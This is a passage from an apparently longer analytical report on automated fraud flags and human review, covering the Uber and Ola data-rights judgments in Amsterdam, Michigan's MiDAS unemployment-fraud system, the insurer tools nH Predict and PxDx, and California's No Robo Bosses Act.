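In three linked judgments on April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what happens between a worker being flagged and losing work. Two judgments concerned Uber and the third concerned Ola, a ride-hailing company with an Indian parent. Drivers backed by a British union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, had brought the cases in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters.

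In one of the Uber cases, four drivers each received a message saying that Uber had deactivated their account for fraud. The decision was final, and three of the four messages gave no details of what the driver had done, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

Uber said that people had made these decisions. Its software used dozens of rules to look for many kinds of fraud, but it only flagged possible cases. Employees on a risk team in Kraków then investigated, and Uber's protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. Two of them had to agree to any deactivation, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which summarises the lower court's ruling. That court had accepted that humans were involved.

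The question mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with her explicit consent. If the company relies on the contract or her consent, it must at least let her have a human intervene, give her side and contest the result.

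Losing an Uber account was clearly serious enough for the rule to apply, since it ended the drivers' contracts and stopped their income from Uber. The dispute was about whether the decisions were "solely" automated. European regulators' guidance says that human involvement must be meaningful, because otherwise a company could escape the rule by having someone click "confirm" on every decision. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three judgments, explains that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

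For three of the four drivers, the appeal court found that Uber had not shown its review to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". That phrase is from a summary by Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who had advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had not contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint reported that Uber had not made clear how well qualified its reviewers were. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, the court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had blocked and then spoken to before making a decision.

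The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account. The court thought the interview made it plausible that a person had really made the decision. An interview also lets the accused add to the evidence between the charge and the verdict, an opportunity Justice White relied on in *Withrow*.

A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers read the same software output and neither talks to the driver, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. Calling the driver could bring in new evidence.

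The judgment was about what Uber could prove. The court did not find that the reviewers had looked at nothing, and because the dispute was about the drivers' data rights, it did not settle whether any driver had committed fraud.

It also leaves the conflict of interest in place. A reviewer can have full authority and competence and still work for a company that wants to reduce fraud losses and keep reviews short. Article 22 can give the company a reason to pay for reviews that change nothing. A proper review in the earlier example took an hour and cost $40. If a two-minute confirmation were enough to make a decision count as human, the company could avoid the rule for about $1.33 per decision. The Amsterdam court made relying on such confirmations riskier by asking for evidence of what the reviewers did.

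### What a driver may learn about the score

The drivers also wanted to know how the companies' software had judged them. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people subject to automated decisions ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Uber and Ola objected that disclosing it would expose trade secrets and help drivers evade the fraud checks. The risk of evasion is real. For example, if five overlong trips trigger a flag, a driver who knows this can avoid the flag by stopping at four.

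The court thought it disproportionate to withhold everything. Metikoš notes that, in the court's view, Uber and Ola could give partial information and still protect their secrets. In the other Uber case, which also covered how the company matched drivers with passengers and set prices, the court held that drivers should learn which factors counted and how much weight each had at an aggregate level. British motorists get less from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which examines the weights in a telematics score but does not pass them on.

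The court limited this right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, which Metikoš criticises. Software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and the accused then needs an explanation just as much. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority ordered a company to explain a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that interviews a driver gives her a better chance to answer the accusation but no longer has to explain how the software came to suspect her. The driver Uber interviewed failed to show that the company had wrongly refused his request for this information.

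Ola's case shows why a driver may need an explanation even if she keeps her account. Ola gave each driver a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, and used them in automated decisions about who got work and at what rates, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. (Despite that title, the ruling was about data rights, not employment status.) Unlike a deactivated driver, one whose fraud score has risen may notice a slow week without realizing that a decision caused it, and she can't contest a decision she doesn't know about. With fewer trips, she also has fewer chances to build up a clean record.

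The court held that Ola had wrongly refused the drivers' requests. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the judgment, Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. Where drivers were entitled to their data in machine-readable form, PDF files were not sufficient.

The drivers did not get the information quickly after winning in the appeal court. On October 5, 2023, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal court's order, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU. Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The case concerned two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Uber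 again argued that it needed to protect trade secrets, and said that "very specific circumstances" had led it to flag the drivers' accounts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* page on the case.

The sum is large for two people's cases, and a company that had to pay it for every driver would soon change its practice. But few drivers take a platform company to court in another country. At €4,000 a day, refusing for another year would have cost Uber €1.46 million, less than 0.01 per cent of its revenue. Uber incurred the penalty for disobeying a court, so the amount would have been the same even if every accusation of fraud had been correct.

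### Blocked until someone looks

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions the company had made between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers on suspicion of fraud and deactivated others, temporarily or permanently, for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber had also failed to tell drivers enough about the automation.

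The fraud signals at Uber were similar to those in Dana's case. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's systems suspended some drivers after flagging them for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Both flags involve a guess about motive. The app can record that a trip was two miles longer than the shortest route or that a driver cancelled after accepting, but it can't record the driver's reason.

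Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Uber told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It also calls the fine disproportionate, arguing that few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the other years and all drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many people the case covers.

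The 2023 judgment was about whether Uber's reviewers had done enough before a final decision. The fine also covers temporary blocks, which take effect before any reviewer is involved. Companies have a reason to block first, since a driver who is cheating could otherwise continue for hours or days. But a block immediately turns a flag into an adverse decision, because a driver who can't accept trips earns nothing. A company could often limit its losses with a milder measure, such as withholding the disputed fares while it asks the driver about them.

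Ratings raise a different problem because passengers monitor the drivers. A new driver with 18 five-star ratings and two one-star ratings averages 4.6, while an experienced driver with 498 five-star ratings and two one-star ratings averages 4.98. A company that removed everyone below 4.7 would drop the new driver and keep the experienced one, although both received two bad ratings. Passengers also face no consequences for giving an unfair rating out of bad temper or prejudice.

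The fine is about a tenth of the $9.8 billion profit that Uber reported for 2024, and would pay for some 24 million reviews at $40 each. If it survives the appeal, it would give platform companies in Europe a strong financial reason to have a person review each flag before blocking a driver. The regulator calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, so, like the earlier penalty payments, it doesn't depend on how many of the suspended drivers were honest. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

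### Forty deactivations in Texas

None of these cases gives an error rate. In 2023, Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Forty said that a platform had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform had ultimately cleared them of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch says this indicates a high error rate.

The survey is good evidence that wrongful deactivations happen, because in these cases the workers say the company reversed its decision. It can't show how common they are, because Human Rights Watch did not choose the workers at random and says the results do not apply to platform workers in general. Even if 19 of 40 randomly chosen workers had been cleared, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 63 per cent.

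The sample could also be biased in either direction. Workers whom a platform removed for good may have left the trade and been harder to find, which would leave too many cleared workers among the 40. But some honest workers probably gave up without appealing, and they would count as never cleared. The figures count people, not deactivations, so a worker with three deactivations appears only once.

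Most of the deactivated workers said they had received no explanation or an inadequate one, and almost all had struggled to understand how to appeal. Appeals generally go through the app or by email to call-centre staff who, according to Human Rights Watch, have little authority to overturn a decision. Review by staff without that authority would not have counted as meaningful human involvement under the GDPR in Amsterdam, but the GDPR doesn't protect drivers in Texas.

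In the same survey, 65 of the 127 respondents said they were fearful or very fearful of deactivation. Forty-four said they could not cover an emergency expense of $400, and another 64 said they would have to borrow or use a credit card. For workers like these, a week's suspension without pay could mean missing the rent, even if they are then cleared, though Uber's European drivers may be better off.

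When a platform clears a worker it has blocked, it has usually learned something new since the block. If the worker supplied the missing fact, the platform could have asked her before blocking her, as Haven could have telephoned Mr S.

### When the record helps the worker

Tracking can protect workers too. A passenger who wants a refund can falsely accuse a driver of taking a detour, and without a location record it would be the driver's word against the passenger's. Drivers also face violence. Uber documented 24,000 assaults and threatened assaults on its drivers between 2017 and 2020, according to Human Rights Watch, and 54 of the 127 workers in Texas said they had experienced verbal abuse at work. A camera in the car might deter some attackers and help identify others.

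The French regulator CNIL did not question Amazon's need for close monitoring to keep its warehouses safe and its service reliable, but it thought the company already had enough other indicators for that. The Conseil d'État accepted that catching storage errors was a good reason to measure scan speed. Both were judging whether the monitoring was proportionate, not measuring whether it reduced injuries or mistakes. An indicator that records pauses might also make a warehouse less safe if workers hurry to avoid triggering it.

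Whether a record clears someone also depends on what the software compares it with. Dana's company has location data for all its other drivers in the city, and their trips across the river were also unusually long in the week of the closure. Her five trips would have looked normal if the software had compared them with those drivers' routes instead of the shortest line on the map.

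## Claims automation: when the software's estimate becomes the verdict

Uber maintained that people made the final decision to remove its drivers, so the Dutch cases depended on how much those people did. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency bought software partly to need fewer staff. From October 2013 to August 2015, the software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), looked for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits, questioned suspects, found them guilty, fined them and began collecting the money. Staff took part in many cases, but MiDAS could do each step without them.

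### Why Michigan wanted it

Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that Michigan's unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3 per cent and that by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. State auditors also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties.

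Most overpayments were not fraud. *Criminalizing the unemployed* (Metro Times, 2015) reports that the US Department of Labor estimated Michigan's overpayments at 7.2 per cent of its unemployment benefits in 2009, and that the state legislature's analysts attributed only 0.7 per cent of benefits to fraud. On those figures, a system that treated every overpayment as fraud would be wrong about nine-tenths of the overpaid money.

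In 2011 the state gave Fast Enterprises a $47 million contract to build MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions managed the project for $18 million, and SAS supplied fraud detection software for $14 million. Metro Times reported that the agency cut its staff by about a third around the time of the launch.

Automation was meant to change the agency's culture as well as save wages. CSG recommended it because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which they thought too punitive, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. The staff may have been too lenient, but their reluctance also protected people who had made honest mistakes.

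### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The court's opinion describes how MiDAS worked. Claimants reported every two weeks whether they had worked, while employers reported wages once a quarter. The software flagged anyone who had received both wages and benefits in the same quarter. That overlap is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a person can work in January, lose her job in February and draw benefits in March without breaking any rule.

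The agency therefore asked employers to list wages week by week. When an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the quarter's total by 13 and assigned the result to every week, a method called income spreading. Kevin Grifka, for example, had earned $9,407.13 in 2015 by the time his employer laid him off in early February. According to a lawsuit described in Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the agency said he had earned $723.62 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks he was out of work.

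Other flags came from disagreements about why a job had ended, since people who quit without good cause can't claim benefits. A lawyer for some of the accused told Undark that the system automatically assumed the employer was right. Carmelita Colvin's employer, a cleaning company, reported that she had quit, but she thought it had laid her off. At a hearing in 2019, the company acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. Employers have a financial interest in these disputes, because US states generally charge higher unemployment taxes to firms whose former workers claim more.

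After a flag, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question offered eight answers, and three of them always led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if she had denied intent in the first question. Those three were "I needed the money", someone else had filed her claim, and someone else had made her regular reports. Honest people who lose their jobs also need money, so choosing "I needed the money" should hardly change the odds of fraud. The form also let people add a statement and evidence, as the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, but the software still decided by the boxes they ticked.

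Many people never replied. Claimants who had chosen electronic mail had 10 days to respond and the others had 14. If they missed the deadline, the software recorded a finding that they had knowingly deceived the agency. Federal reviewers found that most of the intentional fraud cases they examined had been decided this way. MiDAS treated silence as proof of intent to deceive, whereas HMRC treated it as a sign that a family had moved abroad, which might at least explain the lack of a reply.

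People had many innocent reasons for not replying. The software searched back through six years of claims, so its questions went to people who had long since stopped drawing benefits and had no reason to check their online accounts. The email alerts didn't mention fraud. The agency kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier mail had been returned. Calling was little use, since the agency left about 90 per cent of more than 260,000 calls unanswered in one month of 2014, according to a state audit cited by Undark.

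MiDAS then issued two notices with the same title and form number, often with different case numbers, and neither mentioned the other. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. The other accused the claimant of fraud without explaining why the agency thought she had acted on purpose. She had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, or twice that amount if the overpayment was under $500, plus interest of 1 per cent a month.

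Patti Jo Cahoo's former employer said she had quit, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case against her. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she didn't answer it. A year later the agency charged her $7,095 for overpaid benefits and a penalty of $28,380. Someone had opened her account 22 times during that year, and she admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails, but ignoring messages doesn't amount to fraud. The agency overturned the finding in 2017.

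Anyone who missed the 30-day deadline to appeal received a demand for payment. If they didn't pay, MiDAS sent requests to the state and federal tax authorities to seize their refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages. Brian Russell, an electrician, first learned of the accusation when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. He was told the deadline to appeal had passed. He went bankrupt, moved into a friend's basement and skipped some of his diabetes treatment. A judge eventually dismissed the charge.

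### What the staff did

MiDAS logged who moved each case from one stage to the next, and recorded "batch" when the software did it. Some files list employees' names at nearly every stage. But employees who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the software, so a name in the log isn't evidence that anyone considered whether the claimant meant to deceive.

Judging by Hyon Pak's file, the agency seems to have had trouble telling who had decided his case. Pak had answered three questionnaires in 2012 and ignored two more that he apparently took for duplicates. In December 2014 an employee entered his old answers into MiDAS and opened the cases, and about four hours later "batch" closed them. One employee testified that she saw no sign of automation in his case. Another swore that she had decided it herself and would have considered his answers if he had sent any.

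### Where the 93 per cent comes from

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93 per cent error rate, comes from a review by the agency in 2016. The agency rechecked 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged as fraud and found that 20,965 were not fraudulent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93 per cent figure covered only cases the computer had decided automatically.

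The agency then reviewed the remaining cases. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final results.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review (2016), decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review (2017), decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review (2017), flagged by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
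| Full review (2017), all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93 per cent therefore does not apply to everyone MiDAS accused, although Kohl, a law professor who had represented some of the accused, uses it that way in *Automated Stategraft*. The agency reversed 43,928 findings in all, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

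Accounts also differ because some count cases and others count people. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put the total at roughly 50,000 cases and 40,000 people. By August the total had reached 49,910 people and 62,784 cases, not counting another 4,955 cases that claimants had already appealed. The federal court gives 67,740 "individuals", taken from a state spreadsheet. But the agency's two groups of cases add up to 67,739, so the spreadsheet probably listed cases rather than people.

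The court also reports an agency estimate that only about 14.8 per cent of the findings potentially came from "auto-adjudication". In the agency's review, the computer had resolved 64 per cent. The two figures may use different definitions. If a clerk clicked a button to record that no reply had come and the software then found fraud, the case could count either as involving a person or as decided by the computer.

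A reversal did not always mean the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended fraud. They would owe the overpayment but not the penalty of four times that amount. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, which may have cleared some people who had cheated. The review measures how often the agency accused people of fraud without the evidence to support it.

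Even so, these figures are unusually good because Michigan rechecked all the cases that nobody had appealed. Most error rates for combined systems come from the few people who appeal. The weakness is that the agency was reviewing its own work, and by then Congress, the press and a lawsuit were pressing it to correct its errors.

The 44 per cent figure shows that many unsupported findings remained even when a person was involved. It can't show how much difference investigators made, because the cases they received may have been stronger to begin with.

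The agency also faced real fraud. During the pandemic it paid billions of dollars to fraudsters, and an audit in late 2023 found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). MiDAS was poorly suited to finding organised criminals because its rules caught people who didn't answer their mail.

### The penalty fund

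Repaid benefits went back into the fund that pays the unemployed, but penalties and interest went into a separate account that the agency administered. Kohl writes that this account grew from $3 million to more than $69 million a year after MiDAS started. *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a brief for the state legislature, gives yearly figures that make the software's part in this growth look smaller at first and larger later.

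| Fiscal year, ending September 30 | Revenue | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | $16.7 million | $3.1 million |
| 2012–13 (the last before MiDAS) | $26.7 million | $35.1 million |
| 2013–14 | $29.4 million | $63.5 million |
| 2014–15 | $47.7 million | $110.0 million |
| 2015–16 | $61.0 million | $159.5 million |

The $3 million figure is from two years before the launch, and the balance had passed $35 million by the day before MiDAS went live. In the software's first year the balance rose by $28 million, but revenue grew by less than $3 million. The balance grew mainly because the agency spent only about $1 million of the money. Revenue is the better measure of what MiDAS brought in, and it more than doubled between 2012–13 and 2015–16. Employers also pay penalties and interest into the account, and Gielczyk says nobody knows how much of the increase came from people wrongly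 accused.

Carr lists raising revenue among the aims of MiDAS, but politicians seem more likely to have found a use for a windfall than to have planned to raise money by accusing the unemployed. Until 2015, the law allowed the agency to spend the account only on its own administration, and it hardly needed to, because federal funds covered most of those costs. Lawmakers allowed wider uses after revenue had grown. They began paying for job training from the account, and in late 2016 they moved $10 million of it into the state's general budget.

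Once the budget relied on the account, however, the state had a reason to keep collecting penalties, much as North College Hill did with its liquor fines. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, called this a "perverse incentive to collect as much in penalties as possible". In 2017 the legislature weakened the incentive by cutting the penalties and sending part of the money from some of them elsewhere.

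### "Maybe you should turn it off now"

People inside the agency had doubts about MiDAS. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The record doesn't make clear which director he told. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, said she ordered the automatic findings switched off in August 2015 because staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. By then the agency also faced a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*.

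In September 2015 a federal labour official told her that an automated system may not make a finding of fraud. She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. Two months later the Department of Labor formally concluded that Michigan had broken federal law.

The vendor gave a different account of the shutdown. According to Kohl, who quotes an interview in *Time*, it said the system had worked as the state intended, and that people came and said, "I guess maybe you should turn it off now," only when the papers made it a big enough issue.

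Much of this reply is true. An agency team drafted the questionnaire and notices, and the agency's director approved them. If the rule is that silence means fraud, software that finds fraud whenever someone is silent is working correctly, and testing it for bugs would not have saved Cahoo. But the reply leaves out that CSG had recommended automation to overcome the staff's reluctance. The district court allowed the claims against FAST and CSG to continue because it found enough evidence that they had helped cause the harm.

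### Two lawsuits

Of the two main suits for damages, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* was the more successful. Grant Bauserman and others sued the agency in state court in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, which excluded many people MiDAS had accused earlier. In its 2022 *Bauserman* decision, the court held that the plaintiffs could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution. The state then settled for $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*.

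A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reported that about 3,200 people shared the money, which works out to an average of $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. Their lawyer said each would get back more than they had lost. The agency had separately promised $20.8 million in refunds after its own review. But in March 2020, the director of a University of Michigan law clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 of the people MiDAS had charged.

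The other suit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, targeted the contractors and individual officials in federal court. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, taking the complaint's account as true, let a due process claim proceed. Judge David Lawson later found "strong evidence" that MiDAS's procedures fell short of basic due process, but he refused to certify a class because the system had failed people in different ways. Some never got a notice, some got a confusing one, and others lost because of income spreading.

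The individual cases were also less clear-cut than the complaint had suggested. Two of the five plaintiffs, Kristen Mendyk and Khadija Cole, had admitted fraud in settlements with the agency during their bankruptcies. These admissions are hard to interpret. A bankrupt person may sign whatever ends the dispute, and the agency had charged Cole partly because MiDAS put her wages at exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks.

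In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. None of the four had ongoing benefits cut off. The state had taken their money months or years after the notices, and they could have appealed in the meantime. The court held that no earlier case had clearly established that the forms were unconstitutional, and it did not decide whether they were. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending then.

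### An estimate of how long a patient needs

The best-known dispute in health insurance is over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home, by comparing her with records of earlier patients. The tool came from naviHealth, which belongs to UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth also sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, so it pays for the days of care that the tool estimates.

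An accurate estimate can still make a bad rule. Suppose Dana's mother breaks her hip, and half of all patients like her are ready to go home within 17 days. No single number would be a better estimate of her stay than 17 days. But if the insurer stops paying on day 17, it stops too early for the other half. Income spreading had the same flaw, because it treated an average over many weeks as the income earned in each week.

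*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in 2023, alleges that the company used the tool this way. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family says UnitedHealth stopped covering his nursing home care while he still needed it, leaving them to pay for it. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's estimates. The health news site STAT had reported that managers wanted stays to be within 1 per cent of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If managers applied the target to an average over many patients, employees could have extended one patient's stay, but they would have had to offset the extra days with shorter stays for others.

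UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and that medical directors, who are doctors, decide whether to deny coverage under Medicare's rules. If the allegation about discipline is true, this reply is much weaker, even if a doctor signed every denial, because a doctor who sees a file only after other staff have fitted it to the estimate has less information to judge it by.

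In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the other two, which alleged that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients and its duty of good faith under them. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the court could examine whether it had kept that promise without deciding how much care each patient needed. The judge did not find that software had made any decision.

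In March 2026 the court issued an order on discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. The most useful evidence would show how often the medical directors departed from the estimate, in which direction, and what happened to the employees who did.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx is simpler than nH Predict. It compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags the bill if that combination isn't on Cigna's list of accepted pairs. Company doctors then sign the refusals. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each file.

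A second may be enough to confirm that two codes don't match, but not to judge whether the patient needed the test. Cigna says PxDx is a sorting tool that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that because it reviews bills after treatment, it doesn't keep anyone from getting care. If Cigna denies payment, the patient may still have to pay the bill. In the California lawsuit over PxDx, a federal judge dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims in 2025 and let others proceed, without deciding whether Cigna's doctors had reviewed the requests properly.

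### Different machines, similar owners

MiDAS combined far more of the roles than nH Predict or PxDx. It matched the records, filled gaps in them with invented weekly wages, accused people, judged them and started collecting. The two health tools mostly work from records that hospitals and doctors create for other reasons. They don't accuse patients of wrongdoing, and patients aren't fined if they need a nursing home for longer than predicted.

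In the health cases, the conflict arises because the company that pays for the care also chooses the tool, employs the doctors who sign the refusals and sets their targets. A more accurate version of nH Predict would not change this arrangement. Neither would requiring a doctor to sign, since UnitedHealth and Cigna both say their doctors already do. Michigan had partly the same conflict, because the agency owned the software and administered the account that received the penalties.

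The two groups also differ in how much outsiders can find out. Federal and state auditors examined MiDAS, and a public agency under political pressure rechecked tens of thousands of its findings and published the results. A similar review of refusals by UnitedHealth and Cigna would need files that the companies hold.

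## Separating the system that watches from the one that decides

A doctor's signature on a refusal by UnitedHealth or Cigna separates the software from the decision, but the decision is still tied to the insurer's financial interest. The table applies five forms of separation that go further to Dana's car insurer, using the roles introduced at the start: collecting evidence, raising a flag, deciding, hearing an appeal, and gaining or losing money.

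| Form, from weakest to strongest | Roles it splits | Incentive it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| An employee signs each cancellation | Flag and decision, at least on paper | Her employer gains from cancellations and from quick reviews |
| A second model from the same vendor checks the first | Flag and decision | The vendor wants the insurer to renew its contract |
| A walled-off unit decides | Evidence and flag from decision | Both units belong to the company that gains |
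| The law bars the insurer from using driving data for anything but prices | Evidence and decision | The insurer still gains by refusing claims on other evidence |
| A neutral body assigns and pays an outside decider | Decision and money | The insurer still collects the evidence and may choose what to send |

The order is rough. A bar on reusing data, for example, closes one route to a refusal completely and leaves every other route open.

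### A human signature

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee software's decisions. It concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, and that a nominal reviewer can make faulty software look safe. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone.

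Reviewers can catch errors if they have information the software doesn't use. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they overrode the software more often when the score was wrong, probably because they also had the caller's account and the family's records.

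The order of work matters too. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people accepted fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when they had to think for themselves first, for instance by deciding before they saw the suggestion, though they liked this less. An employee who opens Dana's file and sees a score of 0.83 above a "confirm" button would find it hard to disagree. She would do better if she read the voltage log, called Dana and wrote down her own view before seeing the score.

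Several US states now require that a person make the decision when a health insurer refuses care. Since January 2025, California has let only a doctor or another qualified clinician refuse care as medically unnecessary. Software used in these reviews must consider the patient's own records and may not rely only on data about groups, as patients allege nH Predict does. In Arizona, a medical director must review each such refusal individually and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas law is stricter on paper. It forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", but it exempts fraud detection.

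All three leave the clinician with the same employer. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that fund their own health plans, such as Morgan Stanley in the *Roggenkamp* case.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California has extended the same idea to dismissals. Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026, along with several other AI bills that unions had supported (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Hale (2026), in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, describes it as barring an AI from firing someone on its own. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027.

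Under *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a word the law doesn't define, a person must corroborate the result. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use the result. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on the system and, if the employee asks, describe the data about them that the system used.

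The law's weak point is what it counts as corroboration. The bill originally required independent corroboration, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), and an analysis for the California Legislature describes a version in which the reviewer had to conduct an "independent investigation". The final law lets the reviewer use "data that was collected or used to produce" the system's output. Suppose a warehouse dismisses a woman because her scanner was idle for 12 minutes while a conveyor was jammed. The reviewer can open the scanner log, find the 12-minute gap and confirm the finding. This checks that the software read the log correctly, but not why the scanner was idle. The law also lets the reviewer interview witnesses, which would reveal the jam, but doesn't require it.

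Earlier versions of the bill covered "workers" and the deactivation of their accounts. The final version covers employees, so it probably does little for self-employed drivers like those in the Uber cases. It also dropped workers' right to sue. It leaves enforcement to the labor commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

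The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $40, an employer that cared only about this penalty would save money by skipping reviews as long as the chance of having to pay was below 8 per cent. The commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) points out, and a court can award punitive damages. The law is easier to enforce because, once the authorities show that an employer used an automated system in a dismissal, the employer has to prove that it either followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system.

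### A second model

A second model costs less than a human reviewer, and fatigue doesn't affect it, but it helps less the more it repeats the first model's mistakes. The tampering detector described earlier flagged 95 tamperers and 198 honest drivers. If a second detector has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, it will confirm the flags on about 90 tamperers and four honest drivers, so 96 per cent of the confirmed flags will be correct. If it repeats half of the first detector's mistakes about honest drivers, it will confirm the flags on 99 of those drivers, and fewer than half of the confirmed flags will be correct.

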